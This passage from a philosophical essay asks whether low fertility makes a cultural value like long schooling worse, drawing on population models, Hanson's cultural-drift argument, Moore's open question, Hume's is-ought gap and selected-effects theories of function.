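| 3 | 165,814 | 462,274 | 2,160 | 454,815 |
| 4 | 422,825 | 421,322 | 1,296 | 346,295 |

If the insular group retains 85 percent of its children, it barely overtakes the other group in the fourth generation. Its growth matches that of the Amish if a generation lasts 27 years, so overtaking would take a little over a century. With 20 percent retention, the group shrinks in every generation even though its women have six children each.

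Between these extremes, the insular group needs to keep a third of its children to hold its numbers steady, but more than 62.5 percent to ever overtake the open society. At 50 percent it grows by half each generation, yet so many people leave it for the open society that the open society eventually grows at the same rate and stays about twice as large. Even at 85 percent the open society doesn't disappear. It stops shrinking after the fourth generation and settles at about a quarter of the insular group's size because it keeps taking in people born to the other group, much as monasteries recruit other people's children.

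The model is a reasonable guide to what could happen over four generations, but it is nearly worthless over ten because small changes compound. Suppose retention stays at 85 percent but the insular group's fertility falls by a tenth each generation, from 6 to 5.4 to 4.9 and so on. The insular group still overtakes the other group, one generation later than before, but it stops growing after nine generations at about 1 million people. With constant fertility, it would have had 46 million by then.

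Changes of that size are quite likely over 250 years. Parents' influence on family size can weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, the link between the size of the family a woman grew up in and the size of her own halved between the generation of the late 1920s and that of the 1960s, after adjusting for social and economic factors. An insular group's growth would also change its surroundings. The Amish rely on other Americans for hospitals, defence and customers, and a country with an Amish majority would have to provide these in some other way. Farmland would run short, and some branches of the community might relax their rules.

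Birth rates have so far not followed a forecast based on genes. The number of children people have is partly heritable, and a study of 785,604 people, reported by the MRC Epidemiology Unit at Cambridge, linked it to 43 regions of the genome. On the basis of heritability, *Evolution Fertility and the Ageing Population*, a 2013 discussion paper, treated a then-recent rise in rich countries' birth rates as the start of a broad return to above-replacement fertility. Rates have since fallen. Selection for higher fertility may well be happening, but the forces pushing fertility down have so far been stronger.

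### Whether the value is the cause

Even if low fertility is maladaptive for the people who have it, the value under criticism may not be responsible. The Overcoming Bias discussion includes a list of nine suggested causes:

- contraception
- the pursuit of status through city life and long education
- a taste for freedom
- media that raise expectations
- pensions that replace children as support in old age
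- more absorbing entertainment
- relatives who live too far away to help
- urban crowding
- indoor life

Only the pursuit of status and the taste for freedom are clearly values. Most of the others are circumstances that would also affect people with traditional values.

Some evidence suggests that circumstances matter. *Family and Fertility*, which used a large British household survey, found that mothers of a young child were more likely to have a second if they had more help and encouragement from relatives, even after controlling for many social and economic factors. But relatives who help may also want more grandchildren, so it is hard to separate the effect of practical help from that of family values.

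Estonia's history shows that more schooling doesn't have to mean fewer children. Meitern and Hõrak describe how fertility there fell below replacement in the late 1920s, long before the contraceptive pill. It rose in the late 1960s, against the European trend, and by the late 1980s it was higher than in any major region of Europe. The average number of children rose from 1.5–1.7 for people born in 1927 to about 2 for those born in the late 1950s, while education was expanding quickly. One likely reason is that the Soviet state controlled most housing, and young couples with children had a better chance of getting a flat. But this wasn't an experiment, and other policies also favoured early parenthood.

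The Amish are the best evidence that culture does affect fertility. They live under the same laws as their neighbours and have similar access to contraception, yet they have several times as many children, so their way of life must make a large difference. But it combines religious belief with short schooling, nearby relatives and work that children can join in, so the comparison can't show how much any single value contributes.

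The effect of one cause can also depend on another. In the society from the earlier example, fertility fell from 3 to 1.5 as people came to prize long schooling. Suppose that higher housing costs alone would have lowered it to 2.2, and the new regard for schooling alone to 2.6. Then the regard for schooling lowered fertility by 0.4 children if we add it before the housing costs, and by 0.7 if we add it after them. A critic can fairly blame it for a fall in that range, but not for the whole fall of 1.5.

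Kaplan's account raises a problem for Hanson in particular. If people pursue status much as their ancestors did, and only the labour market has changed, then low fertility results from an old tendency that selection once favoured. This is not cultural drift by Hanson's own definition. Low fertility may be just as maladaptive in that case, but it would be poor evidence that modern values have gone wrong.

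### Random drift or a directed change

Hanson's readers have also argued about the word "drift". One commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that even a random walk that starts at an adaptive peak leads away from it, because almost every step from the top goes down. The same commenter thought Hanson was really describing selection at two levels, in which something that benefits individuals spreads at the expense of the group. Others went further and said that ideas now compete with genes for people's time and energy, and are winning. On that view, cultural selection is as strong as ever, but it favours ideas that spread well.

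Fertility is falling in 219 of 236 countries, which is strong evidence against independent random changes. If each country were equally likely to move up or down, about 118 would have falling fertility, and a count above 140 would be very rare. But countries copy one another, so a single random change in a shared elite culture could have produced much of this pattern. Hanson also observes that half a dozen cultural trends all reduce births. Six independent trends would all do so by chance only once in 64 times, but he may have noticed these six because they reduce births, and overlooked others that do not.

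Under random drift, fertility should sometimes recover on its own. A steady bias, whether it comes from copying prestigious people or from the rising cost of a child, will keep pushing fertility down until something stops it. The near-universal decline fits a steady bias much better, but we can't tell from it which bias is responsible, because high-status people to copy and high costs tend to arrive in the same places at the same time. Cases where only one is present would be more informative, such as a poor region where people start watching rich people's television before wages or schools have changed.

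## Ask whether "good" could mean "fit"

Suppose historians confirm that the regard for long schooling lowered fertility from 3 children per woman to 1.5. A critic who calls the new value worse for that reason still needs a premise connecting lower fertility with being worse. The shortest such premise defines "better" as "fitter". On that definition, a value that leaves 360 successors where another would have left 2,900 is worse, and anyone who denies it has misunderstood the word.

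Hardly anyone openly claims that "good" means "fit", and Hanson does not. The claim is still worth testing, because a critic who moves from "maladaptive" to "bad" without giving a reason is relying on something like it. If it were true, the rest of this assessment would also be pointless, because welfare, freedom and knowledge would be good only so far as they raised fitness, and nobody could weigh them against a loss of fitness.

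### Spencer's scale of conduct

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", came closest to defining "good" as "fit". His books were best-sellers, and *The moral consequences of Darwinism*, a chapter of *What Makes Us Moral?*, describes how industrialists such as Andrew Carnegie took them to justify the capitalism that had made them rich.

Spencer defined conduct as acts adjusted to ends, and he thought it became more evolved as the adjustments became finer and served more ends. A cod wanders until it happens upon food, and it has to spawn a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food from far off, defends itself, brushes away flies with a branch and looks after its young. Long life isn't enough to rank an animal high, since an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing very little. Spencer therefore multiplied the length of a life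 by its "breadth", the amount of activity in it. He also counted what an animal does for its offspring and, among humans, whether people can live fully without preventing others from doing so. He thought conduct could reach its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies whose members help one another.

Spencer then looked at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts, a bad umbrella lets in the rain, and a good mother meets her children's needs. In each case "good" means well adjusted to an end. More evolved conduct is better adjusted to the ends of living, raising children and getting on with others, so he concluded that it is the conduct people call good.

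Spencer's scale supports critics of low fertility less than they might expect. It ranks the elephant far above the cod, although the cod lays a million eggs. A society that has 1.5 children per woman, teaches them until they are 25 and keeps them healthy into old age does very well on both length and breadth of life. But Spencer also required the "needful number of young", and 1.5 is too few to replace the parents. His verdict on valuing schooling would therefore be mixed, whereas counting descendants gives a clear one.

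Spencer also moved further from the fitness standard by arguing that praising conduct because it promotes life assumes that life is worth living. He thought optimists and pessimists both settle whether it is by asking if life brings more pleasure than pain. In his view, someone who values preserving life for its own sake is like a miser who has forgotten that money is for spending. Happiness is then the standard, and evolution matters because more evolved conduct tends to produce more happiness.

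The philosopher G. E. Moore doubted that Spencer had made up his mind. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore pointed out that Spencer counts more evolved conduct as better if it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain. But a small amount of very happy life can contain more pleasure than a large amount of life that is barely worth living. If the 360 successors each had a life worth 10 units of pleasure and the 2,900 each had a life worth 1, the totals would be 3,600 and 2,900. The smaller population would then be better if pleasure were the only good, but Spencer's two conditions favour the larger one. He seems to have treated the quantity of life as good in itself, and he gave no argument for this.

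### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that moral philosophers describe how things are and then suddenly conclude how things ought to be, without explaining the step. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, points out that Hume was attacking philosophers who thought reason alone could discover duties. The complaint applies just as well to this argument:

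1. The regard for long schooling halves the birth rate.
2. Therefore, the society ought to give it up.

The conclusion contains an "ought" and the premise doesn't, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Adding more facts of the same kind, such as forecasts of how far the population will shrink and who will replace it, won't help, because someone can accept them all and still reject the conclusion. The argument becomes valid if the critic adds that a society ought not to hold values that halve its birth rate. That premise may be true, but it needs its own defence.

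The biologist Edward O. Wilson made a similar leap when he argued that people ought not to endanger the human gene pool because our genes came from a common pool and will return to one. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that Wilson had left out the premise that we ought to protect the long-term survival of our genes. Curry agrees. But Singer also said that science could never discover ethical premises in human nature, and Curry rightly objects that this doesn't follow from Hume's point about the form of an argument.

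According to Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Wilson was unimpressed by this kind of criticism and replied that science constantly moves from one kind of talk to another. Physicists start with molecules bouncing around a chamber and end with temperature and pressure, so he thought we could likewise start with "humans need the forests" and end with "we ought to preserve them". But the physics example supports Hume. Physicists can make the move because they have a bridge premise, a well-supported law connecting molecular motion to temperature. The inference about forests sounds reasonable because listeners silently supply a bridge premise too, that we ought to preserve what people need.

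The word "need" can also hide the disputed step. This society needs more births to maintain its population, but the critic and the defender disagree about whether it should do so.

However, someone who thinks that "good" means "fit" can avoid Hume's objection. "Tom is a bachelor" implies that Tom is unmarried, even without using the word "unmarried", because of what "bachelor" means. If "worse" meant "less fit", inferring that a value is worse because it is less fit would be just as valid. Hume's gap can't refute the definition, so anyone who rejects the definition needs a separate argument against it.

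### Moore's open question

Moore supplied one in another chapter of his book, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. Whatever definition of "good" anyone proposes, he argued, people can still sensibly ask whether the thing so defined is good. For fitness, the argument runs:

1. If "good" meant "fit", then "this value is fit, but is it good?" would be an empty question, like "Tom is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
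2. It is not an empty question, because people who fully understand both words can wonder about the answer.
3. Therefore, "good" does not mean "fit".

Two demographers could agree on every figure about the society that came to prize schooling, yet one could think it has declined and the other that it has improved. If "declined" meant "became less fit", the second would have miscalculated or misunderstood the word. But they seem to have a real disagreement, which more data on births won't resolve.

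Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying goodness with something else. The name is misleading, since he applied it both to *Naturalistic Ethics* and to theories that define goodness by something outside nature. He also drew the much broader conclusion that goodness is simple and cannot be analysed. Shackel (2021) explains that Moore took "good" to be either complex, meaningless or simple, and tried to rule out the first two. But someone judging a cultural value only needs the narrower conclusion that "good" does not mean "fit", which is compatible with "good" having some other definition.

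The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes Moore's wider position as the autonomy of ethics, the view that moral judgements are a distinct kind of truth that can't be derived from non-moral truths or reduced to them. Hume's gap concerns derivation, so a philosopher can accept it and still think that goodness is a natural property. Moore's argument concerns that kind of reduction.

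William Frankena objected in 1939 that the open-question argument begs the question. A person who sincerely believes that "good" means "fit" will say that the question is closed, and premise 2 is simply the denial of that. Moore could answer that "what is fit is good" looks like a bold claim that needs support, unlike "a bachelor is an unmarried man". This seems right, but a correct definition can look surprising at first. People can use a concept well for years without being able to say what it contains, and then learn something from a good analysis. Perhaps "good" is like that. The usual reply is that an analysis stops looking surprising once people accept it, but no amount of reflection makes "what is fit is good" look trivial.

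Another defect of the definition is that fitness is relative to rivals, so a society's regard for schooling could change from bad to good when a neighbouring country's birth rate collapsed, even though nobody in the society lived any differently. The definition would also have to specify whose fitness it means. A critic who picks reproductive fitness over cultural fitness has to explain why descendants matter more than converts. That explanation would be a reason for caring about fitness, and the definition was attractive because it seemed to make such reasons unnecessary.

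### Water and H2O

Since the 1970s many philosophers have thought that Moore confused words with the things they stand for. In 1700 a person who understood the word "water" could still have asked whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen. It was, but chemists could learn this only by experiment, not by thinking about the word. In the same way, goodness might turn out to be some natural property even though "good" and the name of that property differ in meaning. The demographers' disagreement would then show only that at least one of them hasn't made the discovery yet.

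This is a powerful reply, and it shows that the open-question argument can't settle what goodness is on its own. Several philosophers have tried to supplement it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of their arguments. Derek Parfit argued that the idea of water contains a gap for science to fill. It is roughly the idea of whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, and that turned out to be H2O. He argued that the idea of goodness has no such gap, because being good doesn't mean being whatever plays a certain role.

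Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked readers to imagine another planet where people use "good" much as we do, but where a different property explains their use of the word. If "good" worked like "water", a visitor from that planet who called long schooling good would not contradict someone here who called it bad. They would be talking about two different things, like people who use "water" for two different liquids. But they do seem to contradict each other. The encyclopedia reports no consensus, since some philosophers still rely on Moore's argument and others think the objections defeat it.

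A judge of cultural values doesn't have to wait for a consensus on whether goodness could be a natural property. Even if it could, somebody would still have to show that the property is fitness. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because this explained what they already knew about water, including why an electric current turns it into hydrogen and oxygen. A theory of goodness should likewise agree with most of the moral judgements that people are surest of, even if it corrects some of them.

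Fitness is a poor match for our moral judgments. Ruse notes that the AIDS virus is biologically far more successful than the gorilla, yet nobody thinks it morally superior. A tribe that exterminates its neighbours and settles their land raises its group fitness, but we judge this wrong. Nursing a dying person who has no relatives is good, though it usually doesn't increase the number of anyone's descendants. A theory that identifies goodness with welfare easily gets all three cases right. So the comparison with water may well rescue the idea that goodness is a natural property, but it gives almost no support to the claim that this property is fitness.

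### Inferring that what is natural is good

A much simpler argument often goes by the same name as Moore's fallacy:

1. Early parenthood is natural.
2. Whatever is natural is good.
3. Therefore, early parenthood is good.

The argument fails because premise 2 is false. Smallpox and death in childbirth are natural, but neither is good. Hume's objection to deriving "ought" from "is" doesn't apply, because premise 2 already contains a value judgement. Moore's open-question argument doesn't apply either, unless someone offers premise 2 as a definition.

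Moore argued in *Naturalistic Ethics* that health may well be good, but that this needs a reason, and calling health natural doesn't provide one. People sometimes use health to defend the appeal to nature because it seems both natural and good. Moore replied that disease is natural too, so "healthy" in a purely scientific sense can only mean something like "normal". But Socrates and Shakespeare were far from normal, and their abnormality made them excellent. Books of Moore's day had used evidence that genius is abnormal to suggest that society should not encourage it.

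It is also hard to say which side of the dispute about schooling is the natural one. Most students are physically ready for parenthood long before they graduate. But if Kaplan is right that small families stem from an ancient desire for status, they come from human nature too. Curry reports a more general argument that if everything belongs to nature, every possible state of the world is equally natural, so naturalness can't be a test of anything.

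Some writers appeal instead to the direction of evolution, holding that it leads upward and that people should help it along. According to Ruse, this belief in progress, more than any definition of "good", gave traditional evolutionary ethicists their confidence. They reached very different conclusions from it. Spencer wanted the state to stop helping the poor. The biologist Julian Huxley wanted scientific planning and great public works, and Wilson wanted to save the rainforests. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin emphasised that selection favours cooperation. Each of them probably brought his main values to the study of evolution, since the same history of life could hardly support all four conclusions.

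The history doesn't show steady improvement either. When Australians released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, it killed nearly all the animals it infected. Its death rate soon fell, and *The moral consequences of Darwinism* explains that this was partly because fleas and mosquitoes spread the virus only from living rabbits. Strains that killed quickly had less time to spread, so milder ones took over. In another setting, selection could have made the virus deadlier.

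### Huxley's lecture against the cosmic process

Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather, had been Darwin's most combative defender. In a lecture at Oxford in May 1893, he surprised some of his allies by attacking what he called the "ethics of evolution". Huxley blamed the error on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best", and "best" has a moral flavour. The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* reported at the time his example that, if an ice age returned, the fittest plants might be increasingly stunted and humble ones. In the introduction he added to *Evolution and Ethics* a year later, he wrote that the survivors of the struggle are the fittest only in the sense that they are best adapted to the conditions of the time.

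He had no doubt that people's moral feelings evolved. But their immoral feelings evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Knowing where both kinds of feeling came from gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other. Similarly, he said, scientists may one day explain how the sense of beauty evolved, but their explanation won't make anything more or less beautiful.

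So far this agrees with Hume and Moore. But Huxley also said that a society makes ethical progress by "combating" the cosmic process, his name for the struggle for existence. This is true in many cases, such as caring for the sick, but it can't be a general rule. If we can't infer from fitness alone that something is good, we can't infer that it is bad either. Parents' love for their children raises fitness, and fighting it doesn't improve a society. Huxley's argument means we can't condemn the regard for schooling just because it lowers the birth rate, but the lower birth rate isn't a reason to praise it either.

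Huxley's position is closer to Hanson's than Hanson's vocabulary suggests, because both want to protect things they value from the effects of selection. For Hanson, these include open inquiry. He differs from Huxley mainly in expecting such protection to fail unless the things he values become part of a culture that can compete.

### Values as evolved desires

Curry thinks philosophers are too quick to reject evolutionary ethics, and he offers a version that he believes avoids all the fallacies. He begins with Hume's account of the mind, in which desires set people's goals and reason finds the means. If you want to get to Grand Central Station, and the Number 4 train goes there, you ought to take that train. Moral reasoning has the same structure, but its goals come from desires that promote the common good, such as sympathy, family affection and the wish to punish cheats.

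Evolutionary theory can explain why people have desires like these, because cooperation has often helped those who cooperated. Curry therefore identifies values with the immediate goals of evolved desires, and moral values with the goals of the desires that evolved for cooperation. Critics reply that he has explained why people hold certain values without justifying them. He answers that every justification has to stop somewhere. People say they exercise to stay healthy, and want to be healthy because sickness is painful, but they have no further reason for disliking pain. He compares goodness with sweetness. People evolved a taste for sugar because it gave them energy, and it makes no sense to ask whether sugar is really sweet apart from how it tastes to them.

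This is a serious theory of value, but Moore's argument is a bigger problem for it than Curry allows. Curry reads Moore as agreeing with Hume that goodness is a perception in the mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Moore as believing in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Moore also tested a definition very much like Curry's, that the good is what we desire to desire, and concluded in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that people can still ask whether it is good to desire such a thing. Curry could use the comparison with water to reply that he is describing what values are, not what the word "good" means. He would then have a much stronger case than someone who identifies good with fitness, because what people deeply want is obviously connected with what they consider good.

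If Curry is right, fitness is not the standard, as the comparison with sweetness shows. Selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar helped them survive and reproduce, but an artificially sweetened drink is just as sweet although it contains no energy. Sweetness depends on the taste, whatever purpose the taste evolved to serve. Similarly, selection may have given people a love of children because it led to more descendants, but a couple devoted to an only child can satisfy that love completely.

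On Curry's theory, then, the regard for schooling is worse if it frustrates people's desires or damages the common good. Low fertility matters if people end up with fewer children than they wanted, or if they care about the future of their society and it is shrinking. These complaints may be serious, but how serious depends partly on whether the common good includes people not yet born, and a theory about where moral feelings come from doesn't answer that.

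### An evolved rule of moral inference

The historian of science Robert J. Richards tried to meet Hume's challenge. Richards (1986) argued that humans evolved to reason by certain moral rules, just as they evolved to reason by rules of logic. One moral rule lets people move from "this action enhances the community good" to "I ought to perform it". Someone who sees a child drowning can therefore validly conclude "I ought to try to save this child". This is no fallacy on his account, because the moral rule permits the step just as a rule of logic permits the step from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off".

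Turning a disputed premise into a rule does not make it more secure. A critic could propose the rule "from 'this value lowers fertility', conclude 'we ought to reject it'", and the argument against schooling would then be valid too, but we would still need a reason to accept the rule. That people evolved to follow it is not enough, because people seem to have an equally natural tendency to move from "he belongs to another tribe" to "his suffering is no concern of mine". The rules of logic deserve trust because they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, which would hold even if humans had never evolved to use them.

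Richards also used "ought" for what one can expect in a given situation, as when a forecaster says that the rain ought to stop by noon. Biologists may be able to say in this sense that a person with normal social feelings ought to help the child. But if the person walks away, the prediction was wrong, even though the moral judgement that the person should have helped still holds.

Even if Richards is right despite these problems, his standard is the good of the community, so the regard for schooling is judged by what it does for people in the society. Fitness could be the standard only if "community good" meant group fitness. Moore's question then arises again, because people can ask whether a community that has grown and displaced its neighbours is any better off.

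### Ethics without a foundation

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse agrees that Hume and Moore refuted the older evolutionary ethics, but he thinks both sides were wrong to look for a foundation. Ruse regards morality as an adaptation, like hands and teeth, that makes people good at cooperating. It works because people believe its demands are objective. If they thought "stealing is wrong" merely expressed a feeling, they would soon stop obeying it. So, in his view, selection has produced both the moral feelings and the illusion that they have an objective basis.

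He compares this with spiritualism during the First World War. Grieving families went to mediums and heard comforting messages from dead soldiers. Once we understand how grief produced those experiences, we have no reason to believe that the dead were speaking. He argues that, similarly, once we understand why cooperative animals would feel obligations, we have no reason to believe in moral facts behind the feelings.

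Ruse adds that humans might have evolved a quite different morality, in which people believed they ought to hate their neighbours and kept the peace because everyone feared retaliation. He names it after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, who felt obliged to hate the Russians and knew that they hated him. If there were an objective morality, ours might be wrong and theirs right, and we would have no way of telling. Ruse concludes that no such morality exists. That inference is doubtful, because there could be moral facts that humans are bad at discovering. Whether an evolutionary explanation undermines a belief also matters for judging old traditions, and the question needs a fuller answer there.

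Ruse's theory can't help a critic who wants fitness to be the foundation of ethics, because on that theory ethics has no foundation. The critic can still appeal to feelings that most people share, such as concern for their children and grandchildren. But people don't generally feel that they ought to have as many descendants as possible. Selection shaped moral feelings by their effect on fitness, but the feelings are about kindness, fairness and loyalty. A follower of Ruse who wanted to judge the regard for schooling would therefore have to ask how it affects those things.

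### Arguments that the objections leave alone

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore himself described three ways that evolution can bear on ethics without any fallacy. One could hold that evolution has in fact led to better things. One could treat fitness or evolutionary success as a sign of goodness, because the two usually go together. Or one could use evolutionary theory to find out what people can achieve and how. He thought the first two would seldom be useful, because we would have to know what is good before we could check that evolution leads to it or accompanies it. He did not deny that the third is useful.

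One of the remaining bridge premises, that only what survives can achieve anything, treats fitness as a means. Another, that long survival is evidence of hidden benefit, treats it as a sign. The idea that values have a function they can fail at does neither, but it is still a reason to care about fitness, so refuting the definition of "good" as "fit" doesn't refute it.

A critic can therefore rebuild the argument against the regard for schooling so that none of the three objections applies:

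1. The regard for long schooling has lowered fertility to 1.5 children per woman.
2. With so few children, the society will later have too few workers to look after its old people.
3. It is bad for old people to go without care.
4. Therefore, the regard for long schooling is bad in this respect.

Premise 3 is a judgement of value, so the argument doesn't depend on deriving an "ought" from facts alone. Nor does it depend on defining "good" as "fit" or assuming that large families are good because they are natural. Premise 2 may be false, since machines or migrants might do the work, but economists can investigate that. The verdict also doesn't depend on fitness, because a shortage of workers caused by emigration instead of low fertility would be bad for the same reason.

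Social Darwinists sometimes fell back on an argument of this form. According to *The moral consequences of Darwinism*, they could admit that helping the poor is kind in itself, then warn that it would produce more poor people than society could support and eventually cause more misery. The flaw in this argument was its bad prediction, which someone who objected only that "fit" doesn't mean "good" would have missed.

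The same goes for Hanson, whose main argument is that a shrinking, less innovative world would lose things that people care about. Curry suggests asking anyone who brings up the naturalistic fallacy which of the many fallacies with that name they mean. None of the three applies to this part of Hanson's case, so a critic has to dispute his forecast or the importance of what he expects people to lose.

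## Ask whether values have a function they can fail at

A doctor who calls a patient's heart defective states a medical fact, but she also seems to be saying that something has gone wrong. Nobody accuses her of deriving an "ought" from an "is". If norms about family exist to keep a society going, as hearts exist to pump blood, a critic could fault the regard for long schooling in the same way. The critic would have to show that the norm has a function and no longer performs it, but wouldn't have to define "good" as "fit", a definition that Moore's open-question argument makes hard to defend.

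### How something can have a function and fail at it

A diseased heart still has the function of pumping even if it can't pump, so a thing's function can't be defined as what it actually does. It can't be defined as what most things of its kind do either. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, although attracting mates is what they are for. Resembling something that has a function isn't enough to have that function, since driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar.

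Her solution is to look at history. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did. People have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and pass on the genes for hearts. Hearts also thump, but the noise didn't help anyone survive, so it is only a side effect. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends a similar view, the selected-effects theory, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. This theory can explain malfunction because, as the philosopher Garson puts it, a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition.

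Suppose scattered molecules came together by chance and formed an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would beat as well as the original's, but Millikan accepts the strange consequence that it would have no function, and so could not be defective, because it was not copied from anything.

The theory covers culture too, because Millikan counts customs among the things that have functions. A village custom of early parenthood could have the function of replacing the dead if it lasted because villages with it kept up their numbers. Garson drops the requirement that a thing be copied. He argues that a thing can gain a function by outlasting its rivals because of something it does, and this might apply to some social institutions. But hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, and nobody thinks their hardness is *for* resisting erosion, so he has to exclude such cases. On either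 view, the claim that a custom has a function is a claim about the past and needs evidence.

### Which norm has failed

Suppose early parenthood did have the function of keeping villages populated. It still does that wherever people practise it. In the example, people stopped practising it and came to prize long schooling instead, which makes long schooling a replacement for early parenthood rather than a faulty version of it.

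If the regard for schooling has a function of its own, that function comes from whatever made schooling spread. Perhaps people took it up by copying those with high status, as Boyd and Richerson think, and kept it because it brought them status and good jobs. It still brings both, so if that history is right, it is performing its function well.

The critic could reply that norms about when to have children form one long lineage, and that the modern norm is a bad copy of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a procedure that Neander and Alexander Rosenberg use for organs that lose their use. A biologist traces the lineage and cuts it wherever selection for a particular effect starts or stops. If selection stopped favouring large families when small ones began to spread by imitation, the lineage is cut at that point, and the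 modern norm never had the old function.

According to Millikan's theory, a device with a function can pass functions on to the things it produces, even if nothing like them has existed before. Human beings probably evolved to learn values from one another because this helped their ancestors raise children. A newly learned value could then inherit the function of helping its holder raise children. Millikan adds that such devices sometimes have to work in unsuitable conditions and produce things that can't perform their functions. This fits Hanson's worry quite closely, and it would mean that a value only a century old could be defective.

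But the argument depends on how we describe the function of learning. Copying successful people gave our ancestors useful habits, which brought them food and status, which in turn helped them raise more children. Some philosophers say that only the first effect in such a series is the function and that the rest are benefits of performing it. On that description, a student who copies an admired teacher's small family has learned exactly as people evolved to learn. Even on a looser description, the function of a heart is to pump blood, not to leave descendants, although hearts exist because they helped animals leave descendants.

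### Whether the process that made our values is broken

In *You Are Not Your Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares values to clothes. People identify with their clothes, but they can take them off if they find a stain. He thinks they can do the same with what they admire, forbid and prioritise, because they existed before they learned any of it. They can also look into how they, their parents and their teachers learned these values. If that process turned out to be "seriously broken", they might want to look for less damaged values, even if their neighbours thought them disloyal for a while.

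The selected-effects theory supports this claim less than it seems to. The process Hanson has in mind is mainly selection among cultures. Millikan distinguishes having a purpose from playing a part in a system. Clouds play a part in the water cycle by making rain, but that isn't their purpose. Selection among cultures seems more like a cloud than a heart. It may have kept norms adaptive for thousands of years, but it isn't a copy of earlier selection processes that beat their rivals by keeping norms adaptive, so although it can weaken, it has no function to fail at.

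The human capacity to learn from others does have a function. But the changes Hanson describes, such as fewer cultures and weaker selection among them, are changes in the conditions under which people learn. Millikan observes that a mouse's ability to escape cats is no use under water, and that a mouse's normal conditions are roughly those in which such behaviour helped its ancestors survive. A mouse under water is in serious danger, but it isn't defective. Hanson could accept this and drop the word "broken", since his forecast doesn't depend on it.

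Hanson's readers raised a different difficulty. One replied on Overcoming Bias that "broken" and "harmful" already express values, so anyone who criticises a value has to appeal to another value that the listener holds. If modern values are bad only in a way the listener doesn't care about, the listener has no reason to change. Another reader responded to Hanson's title with "I am also not evolution's values", and didn't want to align their own values with evolution's.

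The first reader is right that the criticism needs a further value, as the comparison with clothes shows. A stain matters to people who care how they look, and they use the same taste to choose a clean shirt. Someone who gave up every value at once would have none left for choosing new ones. But Hanson's argument doesn't require that, because he appeals to harm to people and their communities, which most of his readers do care about. Another commenter suggested that people can hold all their values with some uncertainty and keep checking them against one another, as scientists do with beliefs. Someone who values schooling and also wants grandchildren can revise either wish in light of the other, without a higher standard to rank them. So the first reader's reply refutes the claim that calling values "broken" settles the matter by itself, but not the claim that people should reexamine values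 with a doubtful history.

Hanson blames activists for pushing culture off course. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) presents the same kind of process much more favourably, arguing that the filters through which moral norms pass from one generation to the next favour moral improvement, partly because social movements demand equality and people try out new ways of living together. Hanson and Sauer could agree on who changed the norms and how, and still disagree about whether the process is working, because Hanson judges its results by their adaptiveness and Sauer judges them by well-being, equality and liberty.

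### Why a malfunction need not be a fault

Even if the critic overcomes all this and shows that the regard for schooling is a malfunction, the critic must still show what follows from that. Philosophers say that a heart is "supposed to" pump, and Millikan calls "defective" a normative notion, but by "normative" Garson means only that a thing with a function can fail to perform it. The "should" in "this heart should pump" is not a moral one, just as a forecaster makes no moral claim in saying that it ought to rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers who build on such functions may all agree that no "ought" follows from them without further premises.

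Selection can favour vile effects. Garson mentions the possibility that male jealousy has the function of keeping men alert to their partners' infidelity. If so, a husband who spies on his wife may have a mind that is working properly, and a trusting husband may have a malfunction. Some theorists conjecture that a lack of empathy is advantageous when it is rare, in which case a psychopath's coldness could be doing what selection favoured it for. A custom can have an equally ugly function. If a people spread by raiding its neighbours and seizing their land, its cult of the warrior may have the function of making young men willing to kill, and a boy who refused would then be defective.

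Defenders of the selected-effects theory can easily answer that they were explaining what functions are and never recommended serving them. This answer keeps the theory but drops the bridge premise. A critic of low fertility could instead say that only *good* functions deserve respect, but then the standard is whatever makes them good.

People can also know what a trait is for and have no reason to serve that function. A man who has a vasectomy asks a surgeon to stop a healthy organ from doing its job, and both of them know what that job is. This seems reasonable under the psychologist Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a *harmful* dysfunction, which excludes failures that harm nobody. A failing heart is bad because the patient will be breathless and die. If the regard for schooling is bad in a comparable way, the critic should be able to say whom it harms, and can then make the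 argument without mentioning function.

Traits can also lose their functions. An emu's ancestors had wings for flying, but its own small wings no longer have that function, and it would be odd to call every emu defective for not flying. Several philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. This view is awkward for Hanson, who thinks selection among cultures has been weak for over a century. If he is right, the old norms about family may have been losing their function in the same period that he says people stopped living up to them.

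A defender can soften this point in two ways. The first comes from the philosopher Peter Schwartz, who suggests that a trait keeps its function for a time without selection if it is still useful and there is no variation for selection to work on. Early parenthood might still be useful, but it doesn't obviously lack variation, since people in the example have abandoned it. The second is to define functions without reference to history. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* defends the view that a trait's functions are its regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, reproduction, development and helping others. On this view, long schooling contributes to development but takes away from reproduction, and someone still has to decide which matters more.

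### Kitcher's remedy for failures of altruism

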